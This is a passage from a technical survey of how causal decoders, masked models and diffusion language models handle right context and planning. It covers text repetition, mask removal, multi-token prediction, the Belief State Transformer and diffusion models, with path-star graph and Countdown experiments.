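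The researchers fine-tuned seven open decoders in the same way under each condition. In addition to giving the text once or several times, they tried removing the causal mask from all layers or only from the middle third. The table shows the F1 score averaged over the four tasks, each with five runs:

| Model | Text once | Text twice | Mask removed everywhere | Mask removed in the middle third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
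| Gemma2-2B | 70.47 | 81.75 | 81.21 | 81.33 |
| Gemma-7B | 73.50 | 81.69 | 79.20 | 81.79 |
| Gemma2-9B | 72.81 | 82.58 | 82.15 | 82.51 |
| Mistral-7B | 72.44 | 83.08 | 83.34 | 83.35 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 62.88 | 78.19 | 75.39 | 76.60 |
| Qwen3-4B | 66.27 | 80.80 | 78.33 | 78.94 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.89 | 79.98 | 78.86 | 79.73 |

The second copy raised the average by 8 to 15 points. Without it, all seven decoders scored below the 78.53 of RoBERTa, a masked model with 0.35 billion parameters. Mistral, with about twenty times as many parameters, was six points behind. So word labelling does need right context, and the good results that Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues got from causally trained models must have depended on the two-way attention those models gained in fine-tuning.

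With a second copy of the text, most of the decoders outperformed RoBERTa, but they had the advantage of being larger. Kukić and colleagues made a fairer comparison using Qwen3-0.6B and a version of it cut down to 0.34 billion parameters. With the text repeated, these did about as well as RoBERTa.

The benefit varied by task. For Mistral, the second copy raised the score for names from 77.88 to 93.67, but the score for event words only from 69.77 to 74.89, and the event scores varied a lot between runs. Names may benefit more partly because they are often several words long, and partly because the experiment takes each word's label from its first token. If the vocabulary splits "Thames" into "Th" and "ames", a plain decoder has to label the word after seeing only "Th" of it. Unusual names are especially likely to be split. In these cases, some of what the second copy adds is the rest of the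 same word, which the decoder would also see if it labeled the word at its last token.

### How many copies, and how many layers

Springer and colleagues found that more than two copies didn't improve embeddings of whole texts. For word labels, Kukić and colleagues report that further copies usually helped, though scores levelled off at three to five. More than two copies gave the best result in 24 of the 28 combinations of model and task. This count favours the larger numbers because it compares the best of three settings (three, five and nine copies) with single settings of the other methods. The gains are also small. Mistral's average rose from 83.08 with two copies to 83.79 with five, a difference well within the variation between runs. The two smallest of the seven models often did worse with many copies. Nearly all the benefit of repetition comes from the first extra copy, as one would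 expect if seeing the later words matters more than the additional processing.

Repetition makes the input longer, so the researchers also removed Mistral's upper layers before fine-tuning to save time. Stopping before layer 9 of 32 made the labels clearly worse, especially with only two copies, but stopping before layer 19 or 24 made them only slightly worse. With three copies and a stop at layer 24, the model took about as long as the full model takes to read the text once. The second copy has access to the whole text from the first layer, but the model evidently needs several more layers to use it well.

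The columns on mask removal suggest which layers those are. In all seven models, allowing two-way attention only in the middle third of the layers worked at least as well as allowing it in every layer. Two-way attention in the middle layers is therefore enough for these labels. In the causal decoders that Scott and colleagues studied, the senses of ambiguous words were also furthest apart in the middle layers. Removing the mask from the outer layers may still help, but disrupt the trained model enough to cancel the benefit, so the experiment doesn't rule out that masked models use those layers too.

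### Repeated prompts and copied answers

Repetition should also help when a prompt gives a document before a question. If the whole prompt appears twice, the second copy of the document comes after the first copy of the question, so the model can use the question when processing that second copy. Kukić et al. cite two studies of this kind of rereading, Xu et al. (2024) and Leviathan et al. (2025).

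An earlier experiment shows one way repetition can fail to help. Gong and colleagues gave LLaMA four worked examples before each question and replaced the natural labels with meaningless ones, so that the model had to learn from the examples which label belonged to which kind of text. They put extra copies of the second, third and fourth examples at the front, so that even the first example came after the others. The repetition alone brought little improvement. When the model reached an example for the second time, it could copy the answer given the first time without working out the rule.

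The researchers then limited how far back each example could attend, so that it saw every other example exactly once and never its own earlier copy. With this limit, the 30-billion-parameter model performed 8.4% better on average than with ordinary prompts, and the 65-billion-parameter model performed 10.5% better. On MMLU, the larger model improved only from 62.20% to 63.66%. In the labelling experiments of Kukić and colleagues, the model can't copy labels from the first copy because it contains none. When repeated prompts include worked examples, more access to later text helps only if it doesn't also let the model copy the answers.

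### Taking the mask off a trained decoder

Removing the causal mask does not change a model's weights, but the model then needs further training, as Gong and colleagues found with LLaMA. *LLM2Vec* (2024) trains the model in two stages, first to fill in hidden tokens and then, on unlabelled text, to produce better sentence embeddings.

Two studies disagree about how well such a conversion works. Weller and colleagues trained their causal models on 50 billion further tokens with two-way attention. On MNLI, the converted models did about as well as the original decoders, and a masked model with 400 million parameters beat a converted one with 1 billion. In search, conversion helped at every size, but the converted models still scored slightly below the masked ones (41.4 against 42.2 at 400 million parameters). Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues gave their causal model further masked training,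 after which it equalled a purely masked model on question answering and search and beat it on classification. Both models had received the same total amount of training.

The studies may disagree because they spent different shares of training on conversion. The longest conversion by Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues used about 52 billion tokens after an original training of 100 billion, so it made up about a third of the total. Weller and colleagues used 50 billion tokens after about 2 trillion, which is about 2% of the total. They add that models learn faster from limited data with causal training, which would favour the converted model when the total is only about 150 billion tokens. The result from Weller and colleagues is probably the better guide for large decoders already trained on trillions of tokens.

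### Why whole texts gain so little

Removing the mask has worked much less well when the aim is a single vector for a whole text. In *Causal2Vec*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned several decoders for this purpose with and without the mask. Removing it lowered the average score on 30 datasets for every model except Mistral-7B. They attribute the drop to the mismatch between the attention a model was originally trained with and the attention it has once the mask is removed.

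That mismatch also exists for word labels, yet removing the mask improved every model on that task by at least five points. The results differ because the tasks use different states. A text embedding from a causal decoder is usually the state at the last token, which can already draw on the whole text, so removing the mask adds little to offset the harm from the mismatch. The label for a sentence's second word comes from a state that, with the mask in place, can't draw on most of the sentence, so removing the mask helps much more than the mismatch hurts.

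Scores on the full benchmark of 56 datasets fit this explanation. They cover search, classification, clustering and other uses of text embeddings:

| Method | Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| LLM2Vec, with the mask removed | 61.85 | 64.80 |
| Echo embeddings, with the text repeated | 62.01 | 64.68 |
| Causal2Vec, with a summary placed first | 62.63 | 66.10 |

Repetition and mask removal score within 0.2 points of each other. Lin and colleagues use another method to work around the mask. A masked model with 110 million parameters reads the text and condenses it into one vector. A small network converts this vector into the form of a word embedding, and the decoder receives it before the text. The decoder therefore has a rough summary of the whole text when it processes each word, with almost no extra computation.

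Across the 30 datasets, adding the summary raised the score by 0.38 points for the smaller decoder and 0.60 for Mistral. Including the decoder's state at the summary in the final embedding added another 0.64 and 0.41 points, respectively. Joining the masked model's embedding to the decoder's did worse, so the decoder seems to make some use of the summary while processing the text. But the summary comes from a model already trained to produce embeddings, so it may contribute more than missing context. Using two, four or eight summary vectors instead of one did not improve the score.

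Lin and colleagues also removed the mask in decoders that already had the summary, and the scores of three models dropped by 0.31, 0.32 and 0.08 points. This is weak evidence against two-way attention, because the summary had supplied part of what the later words could add, and the differences are small for single training runs. The researchers also have an interest in the result, since their method competes with mask removal.

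The last token's state also has a drawback. Although it is computed from the whole text, it depends heavily on the words closest to it. When Lin and colleagues added irrelevant text at the end of the input, the score of an ordinary Mistral embedding fell by 6.15 points, compared with 4.90 for their method. Averaging over all the words would reduce this dependence, but it would include early states computed without the later words, as in the sentences that begin "She loves summer". Echo embeddings solve that problem by averaging over the second copy of the text.

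### How much the early states lacked

The gain from a second copy is a rough measure of how much information needed for the task was missing from the early states. It may be too high, because each word also goes through all the layers a second time. Removing the mask helps check this because it adds no tokens and hardly any computation. In the seven decoders of Kukić and colleagues, removing the mask everywhere recovered between 70% and 102% of the gain from the second copy. Most of that gain must therefore come from the later words rather than the extra processing.

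Mask removal, by contrast, probably underestimates the gain, because it forces the model to work with states unlike those it was trained on, and a short fine-tuning run may not fully correct for this. Mistral-7B should give the most reliable estimate, because it tolerates removal unusually well, and the two methods give it similar gains of 10.6 and 10.9 points. The left-to-right BERT of 2018 also lost about ten points on SQuAD, which likewise requires a decision at each word, though the similarity may be a coincidence. We think ten points is a reasonable estimate for tasks of this kind, although in the labelling experiments an unknown part of the gain comes from words split into several tokens.

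Researchers could improve the estimate with a simple control: replace the first copy with unrelated text of the same length and fine-tune the model on that. This would lengthen the input without supplying the later words, although the model might make little use of the extra positions. A closer control would end the first copy just before the word to be labelled. The model would then process the left context twice without access to the later words, but every word would need a separate run.

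These gains also show that, for labelling words in sentences written by others, predicting the later text was a poor substitute for seeing it. The plain decoders had ten passes through the labelled training data to learn to use whatever information about the coming words their states contained, but they still scored 8 to 15 points lower than the same models given a second copy of the sentence.

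## Writing tasks in which a later token must be settled first

A masked model labels words better than a causal decoder because it can attend to the later words. When it writes a text from nothing, however, it starts with only a row of placeholders, so at the outset it has no more right context than the decoder does. The placeholders after "bank", for example, carry no information about the words that will replace them.

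The masked model can, however, choose the order in which it fills the positions. It can settle the last word first and then use it as right context for the others. The chain rule of probability allows this, because the probability of a text splits into steps for any order $\sigma$ of its positions:

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{k=1}^{n} p\big(x_{\sigma(k)}\mid x_{\sigma(1)},\dots,x_{\sigma(k-1)}\big)$$

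Writing from left to right is the case $\sigma(k)=k$. A model that got every step right would produce the same texts in any order, but some orders contain steps that are much harder to compute. In the answer to 456 + 544, the first digit depends on a carry that runs through all the columns, while the last digit depends on only one column. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, found that a small transformer learned three-digit addition from fewer examples when it wrote the answer backwards. They also designed a task that a model can learn in one order but can only guess at in another.

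### A star with several arms

A path-star graph has a central start node from which *d* arms extend, all of the same length. The nodes have random numbers as labels. The model receives a shuffled list of the edges, the start and a goal at the end of one arm, and has to write the path from start to goal. Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, gives an example with three arms, start 4 and goal 7:

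$$9\to1,\quad 10\to6,\quad 8\to2,\quad 2\to7,\quad 1\to3,\quad 4\to8,\quad 4\to5,\quad 5\to10,\quad 4\to9$$

Three edges leave node 4, and nothing about them shows which arm ends at 7. One has to trace the arm back from the goal. Node 7 comes from 2, 2 comes from 8, and 8 comes from 4, so the path is 4, 8, 2, 7. Choosing the second node, 8, requires this whole trace. The nodes after it are easy to choose because only one edge leaves 8 and only one leaves 2.

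The edges and the goal all come before the answer, so the model can see everything that determines the path, even with a causal mask. It only has to learn how to compute the path.

In ordinary training, the model predicts each node of the path with the correct earlier nodes in view. Bachmann and Nagarajan trained several models this way on 200,000 graphs and tested them on new graphs of the same shape. The table gives the share of correct paths for GPT-2 Large, a pretrained model with 36 layers, on arms of five nodes including the start:

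| Number of arms | Guessing an arm | Path written forwards | Path written backwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 48.9% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 20% | 19.4% | 99.6% |
| 10 | 10% | 10.3% | 99.8% |
| 20 | 5% | 3.5% | 99.9% |

A small transformer and Mamba, a recurrent model without attention, did no better on the forward path. The models had learned to follow an arm but not to choose the right one. On every graph except the one with 20 arms, when given a random neighbour of the start as the first step, they followed that arm to its end almost every time, whether or not it led to the goal.

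Bachmann and Nagarajan attribute the failure to how easy the later steps are. Given the correct previous node, a model can predict the next one by looking up a single edge. They call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do sums but was reacting to its trainer. Once a model has learned the lookup, its errors on the later nodes are close to zero, so those nodes contribute almost no gradient. Pre-caching is learned from errors at later positions, so only the loss on the first step can still teach the model to trace the arm.

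That loss gives little guidance, because a trace with one wrong step ends at an arbitrary node and scores no better than a trace that is wrong throughout. If the model had ten candidate operations for each of four steps, it would have to find the right combination among 10,000. The model can avoid this search by writing the path backwards. Only one edge leads to 7, so the model can find each node with one lookup.

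### Why the first step is hard to learn

The first step is hard to learn even by itself. Bachmann and Nagarajan also trained GPT-2 Large to predict only that step, and with five arms it was right 18.9% of the time. The easy steps therefore don't actively prevent a model from learning the first one, but the lookup removes the help that the rest of the path could have given.

Frydenlund looked for the cause in the way the graph appears in the prompt. He trained small models on two million examples, with 11 runs per setting, and counted the runs that learned the task. When he kept the edges of each arm together and in order, a causal decoder learned two-arm graphs in every run but five-arm graphs in only one. When he also put the start and goal before the graph, it learned all the sizes in every run. With shuffled edges, it never learned the task, whether or not the start and goal came first.

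Part of the difficulty is therefore that the model lacks right context while it reads the prompt. The state at an edge can draw only on edges listed earlier, and if the goal comes last, none of these states can depend on it. But reading in both directions isn't enough either, since a model with a two-way encoder and a causal decoder seldom learned the shuffled version. A purely two-way model learned it in at least 91% of runs once Frydenlund gave it more layers and extra examples that paired the same graph with different goals. He also proved that a causal decoder can represent a solution.

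*Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) left open whether ordinary training could ever find one. Trainin, Abend and colleagues (2026) showed that it can in *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks*. They trained causal decoders on up to 50 million different graphs to predict the edge list as well as the path, and the decoders got more than 95% of paths right in most settings. Decoders trained on the same amount of data without a loss on the edge list failed.

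Surprisingly, predicting random edges helps, and Trainin and colleagues leave the reason open. It may teach the model to connect each mention of a node with earlier mentions, which is also part of the trace. Their result refutes the strong claim that left-to-right models cannot learn this kind of task, but it took 250 times as many graphs as the original experiment.

### Predicting several tokens at once

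A different remedy keeps the left-to-right writing and changes what the model has to predict in training. In *multi-token prediction*, each state has *k* output heads, and head *m* predicts the token *m* places ahead:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{kn}\sum_{m=1}^{k}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_m(x_{i+m}\mid x_{\le i})$$

In the example, the state at 4 now has to predict 8, 2 and 7 without having any of them as input. The model can no longer get 2 by looking up an edge from 8, because it has yet to determine that 8 is right. More of the training signal therefore depends on choosing the correct arm.

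Bachmann and Nagarajan tried an extreme form of this by replacing the whole answer in the input with dummy tokens. GPT-2 Large then solved 99.0% of graphs with five arms and 97.8% with ten. During training on the five-arm graphs, it became accurate on the later nodes first, which suggests it was learning to work back from the goal. The method failed on graphs with two arms of 20 nodes, and the small transformer solved only the easiest graphs.

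In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models with separate prediction heads and used only the first to generate output. On graphs with two arms of five nodes, accuracy stayed at 50% with ordinary training, however much data they used. Adding one head raised it to 100% with 500,000 examples.

The next experiment replaced the star with a binary tree, where the path branches at every intermediate node and a simple lookup never suffices. Ordinary training made progress on this task, but multi-token prediction still did better in most settings, so blocking the lookup can't be its only benefit. Multi-token prediction also helped on Countdown, where the model has to combine given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target, and on 3-SAT, where it has to assign true or false to variables so that a list of conditions is satisfied.

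| Tokens predicted at each position | Countdown | 3-SAT |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary training) | 60.3% | 10.4% |
| 2 | 60.4% | 28.2% |
| 5 | 62.8% | 82.8% |
| 7 | 64.9% | 87.5% |

The gain is small on Countdown and very large on 3-SAT, although both puzzles require the model to consider later choices before it writes the first.

To explain the effect, Huang and colleagues analysed a simplified model with two attention layers on three-node paths (start, middle and goal). The prompt lists each edge as two adjacent tokens and ends with the goal followed by the start. The second head must predict the goal from the first layer's output. Because the goal always comes just before the start, this trains the first layer to copy the preceding token at every position. In the edge list, the middle node comes just before the goal, so the first layer copies it to the goal's position. The second layer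 then only has to find that position by matching the goal and retrieve the middle node.

With ordinary training, the first layer receives its gradient only through the second layer, which is still untrained. Huang and colleagues prove that this gradient pushes the first layer away from copying the preceding token. The extra head's task requires no planning, since the goal is already in the prompt, but training on it develops a component that planning depends on. The proof depends on this prompt's layout, though the researchers found the same attention pattern in an ordinary eight-layer transformer on graphs with five arms.

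Other results on five-arm graphs are less encouraging. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* reports that eight-layer models with four heads failed when the arms had five nodes, while a model trained to predict the order in which upcoming tokens appear solved them all. The design of the heads may matter. Huang and colleagues use single linear maps as heads, so the shared layers have to do the computation. The heads in the other experiment are larger and could do some of that computation themselves, which wouldn't help the model write.

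### The Belief State Transformer

Hu, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *The Belief State Transformer*, go further and make each state answer for the whole rest of the text. Their model has two encoders. A forward encoder *F* reads a prefix from left to right, and a backward encoder *B* reads a suffix from right to left. From the two resulting vectors, one head predicts the token after the prefix and the other predicts the token before the suffix. For a prefix that ends at *t* and a suffix that starts at *s*, the loss is

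$$-\log p_{\text{next}}\big(x_{t+1}\mid F(x_{\le t}),B(x_{\ge s})\big)\;-\;\log p_{\text{prev}}\big(x_{s-1}\mid F(x_{\le t}),B(x_{\ge s})\big)$$

Training covers all pairs of prefix and suffix. For the prefix that ends at the start node 4, the second head has to predict 7 when the suffix is empty, 2 when the suffix is 7, and 8 when the suffix is 2, 7. Each prediction would be an easy lookup in the edge list, but the head receives only the forward encoder's vector in place of that list. The vector therefore has to contain either the graph or the path, and the first head can then read the next node from it.

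To generate text, Hu and colleagues replace the backward encoder with a fixed vector that represents an empty suffix, so the model runs like any causal decoder. It solved all three kinds of graph they tried, which had two arms of five nodes, five arms of five nodes, and two arms of 20 nodes. Ordinary decoders given the same data and at least as much computation did no better than guessing, and a multi-token model solved only the smallest graphs. Removing either the backward encoder or the previous-token prediction task from training reduced the new model to guessing.

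Hu and colleagues also prove that a perfectly trained model of this kind has a *belief state* at every position, a vector from which one could generate the whole continuation with the right probabilities. They apply the chain rule backward from the end of the text. The forward vector and an empty suffix give the probabilities of the last token, the same vector and that token give the probabilities of the token before it, and so on back to the first token after the current position. Such a state holds all the information that the earlier text gives about later text.

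Multi-token prediction doesn't guarantee this. Suppose a text continues with either "New York" or "Los Angeles", each with probability one half. The first head assigns one half each to "New" and "Los", and the second does the same for "York" and "Angeles". Both predictions are exact, but they don't specify which words belong together.

The training methods therefore differ in how strongly they encourage preparation. Ordinary training rewards preparation only when a later prediction would be worse without it, and on the path-star task none would be. Multi-token prediction directly penalises a state for each of the next *k* tokens it fails to predict, and the Belief State Transformer extends this to the end of the text.

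Because of this extra demand, the original Belief State Transformer trained on children's stories at about a fifteenth of the speed of an ordinary decoder. It also predicted the next token worse, with a loss of 1.013 compared with 0.929. A revised version, which uses 2% of the prefix-suffix pairs and gives most of the weight to plain next-token prediction, reached a loss of 0.926 at about a quarter of the decoder's speed. It is unclear whether this faster version still learns to trace an arm, because the path-star results come from the original.

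### Filling in the goal first

Masked diffusion language models are masked models built for writing. In training, they learn to restore texts with anywhere from a few to all of their tokens hidden. To write, the model starts with only placeholders, predicts a token for every placeholder at once, keeps the predictions it is most confident about, and repeats the process for the rest.

Trainin and colleagues compared such a model with a causal decoder under nearly equal conditions. Both had the same 12-layer design with about 21 million parameters, the same optimiser and the same kind of training data. As the graphs grew, the causal decoder needed far more examples than the diffusion model to solve the task, and the gap remained in smaller and larger versions of both models.

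The diffusion model filled in the path from the goal back to the start, although nobody had trained it in that order. The goal is in the prompt, so the last position is the easiest to fill, and the model can then easily look up each earlier node from the one after it. On a graph that branches next to both the start and the goal, the model began at a known node in the middle and worked outwards.

The researchers confirmed that the order explains the advantage by training both models on three variants of the task: writing the path backwards, predicting only the first step, and continuing after being told the first step. In each variant, the two models needed about the same number of examples.

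The course of training fits this too. The diffusion model's accuracy rose in a single jump, while the causal decoder's rose in two, the first coinciding with the diffusion model's. Presumably both models learned to look up edges at that point. The diffusion model needed nothing more, but the decoder still had to learn to combine the lookups into a trace. Trainin and colleagues conclude that the diffusion model found a way to avoid looking ahead rather than learning to do it. The causal decoder that finally succeeds has prepared more of the path internally than the diffusion model has.

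Frydenlund's two-way models, by contrast, did not use the reverse order, and they wrote a whole arm in one step as accurately as in several. The arms in his graphs had only five nodes, so a network with enough layers could trace one in a single pass. Doing the same for the 20-node arms in the later study is much harder.

### Poems and puzzles in large models

*Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025) introduced LLaDA, a masked diffusion model with 8 billion parameters. One of its tests used 496 pairs of neighbouring lines from famous Chinese poems. The models received one line and had to supply the next or the preceding one:

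| Model | Next line | Preceding line |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.7% | 34.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.9% | 38.0% |
| LLaDA 8B | 48.8% | 42.4% |

LLaDA is almost as good at supplying the preceding line as the next one, but it is only slightly ahead of the causal models on the preceding line and far behind them on the next. The test also has little to do with planning, because a causal model asked for the preceding line already has the later line in its left context, as part of the prompt. It struggles because it learned the two lines in one order and has to recall them in the other.

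Puzzles such as Countdown are a better test, because a first calculation is useful only if the remaining numbers can still reach the target. *Beyond Autoregression* (2024) reports that a 6-million-parameter diffusion model trained for Countdown beat a 303-million-parameter GPT-2 trained from scratch and a pretrained 13-billion-parameter LLaMA. *Dream 7B* (2025) reports that the general-purpose diffusion model of the same name clearly outperformed causal models of similar size on Countdown and Sudoku.

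Other comparisons at about 8 billion parameters show a smaller advantage for masked models, or none. In *LaDiR* (2025), a fine-tuned LLaDA scored only a few points higher than a fine-tuned LLaMA on a version of Countdown, since the paper's new method beat LLaDA by just over 20 points and LLaMA by just over 25. *Think First, Diffuse Fast* (2026) found that LLaDA and Llama 3.1 had the same baseline score on 256 Countdown puzzles.

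None of these comparisons keeps size, data and computation equal. Dream, for example, began as a copy of Qwen2.5, so it had that model's training as well as its own. Trainin and colleagues do not treat their tests of finished models as a controlled comparison, since the models also differed in training and in how they generated text. In those tests, DiffusionGemma, which Google derived from its causal model Gemma 4, did best on Countdown and Sudoku but poorly on trip planning, mostly because its answers were in the wrong format. The small-scale experiment is better evidence that the order of writing matters, but how much it matters for large models remains uncertain.

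A model that can choose the order in which it fills in tokens can still fail at such puzzles. In *Mask-Aware Policy Gradients for Diffusion Language Models* (2026), the instruction-tuned LLaDA solved at most 28% of Sudokus and 19% of Countdown puzzles. An existing reinforcement learning method raised these figures to 94% and 71%, and the paper's own method did slightly better.

Diffusion models have been catching up with causal models as general language models. *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) describes LLaDA as weaker than strong causal models such as Qwen2.5, and presents a better successor of the same size. It also cites studies in which diffusion models outperformed causal models when training had to repeat a limited amount of data. In *LLaDA2.0*, Bie, Cao and colleagues (2025) scaled diffusion models to 100 billion parameters.

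### The price of a free order

A model that can fill positions in any order has more to learn. For a text of *n* tokens, a causal decoder learns *n* kinds of prediction, one for each prefix. A masked model may have to predict any token from any selection of the others, which makes $n\,2^{n-1}$ kinds, or 80 instead of 5 for a five-token text. Trainin and colleagues cite *Train for the Worst, Plan for the Best* (2025) for the point that diffusion training poses a harder class of problems, and they suggest that this difficulty may also be what helps with planning.

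LLaDA also needs more computation to write. A causal decoder stores the keys and values of past tokens. *Can You Detect the Difference?* (2025) explains that LLaDA can't do this because every new token can change the states at all the other positions. Each step therefore processes the whole text again. At one token per step, a 256-token text requires computing states for 256 × 256 = 65,536 positions, compared with 256 in a causal decoder.

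Filling several positions per step saves time, but the tokens can conflict. If "New York" and "Los Angeles" are equally likely and the model draws both words independently, half of the results will be "New Angeles" or "Los York". Even when only one answer is correct, a single pass may not be enough to compute it. On arms of 20 nodes, Trainin and colleagues' diffusion model got 99.96% of nodes right at one token per step, 99.6% at two, 76% at four and 36% at eight. In the middle of the path, accuracy at eight tokens per step was about 4%.

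Mistakes can also be hard to undo. LLaDA can mask uncertain predictions again and replace them later, but this doesn't help with a wrong token the model is confident about. If such a token stays, it becomes misleading context for the tokens to its left. A causal decoder can't delete its mistakes either, but it can write a correction later in the text.

Diffusion models usually write long texts in blocks from left to right, so they must write each block before the ones that follow, as a causal decoder must with tokens. When Trainin and colleagues split a path of ten nodes into two blocks, the model filled the first block forwards because the positions near the goal weren't available yet. It worked backwards only in the second block.

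### Writing the end first as a draft

A causal decoder can get the benefit of another order by writing a draft before the answer. On the path-star example, it could first write 7, 2, 8, 4 and then copy that in reverse as the answer. Each node of the draft takes one lookup, and the whole path is in the model's left context when it chooses the first step of the answer.

*Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) analyses this strategy of drafting the later tokens first, using paths in a tree. It shows how a transformer with one layer and two attention heads can write the path from the goal to the root, then write it again from the root to the goal. This doubles the number of steps, but one layer is enough because the model never has to trace the whole path in a single pass. A written draft also contains the exact later tokens, while a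 hidden state may hold only a rough estimate of them.

Diffusion models benefit from plans too, even though they can fill positions in any order. *Think First, Diffuse Fast* gave Llama 3.1 and the diffusion model LLaDA the same plans, which a left-to-right model had written in advance. Both improved by 12.1 points on Countdown. LLaDA gained 11.6 points on school mathematics and 12.8 on programming, compared with 5.7 and 1.3 for Llama.

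The model has to learn to write useful drafts, however, and finished texts seldom contain them. Bachmann and Nagarajan describe a story in which Bob turns against his friend Alex and later proves to be a double agent. The writer must choose the secret before writing the betrayal, but a model in training, like a reader, meets the betrayal first. Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that a model trained only on such stories would invent betrayals at random and explain them afterwards. They have not tested this, and the "rabbit" couplet shows that ordinary training can produce at least short plans. A model that first writes "Bob is a double agent" in an outline doesn't need to keep the secret in its hidden states, but it has to learn to outline from examples that include the outline or from training that rewards the finished story.
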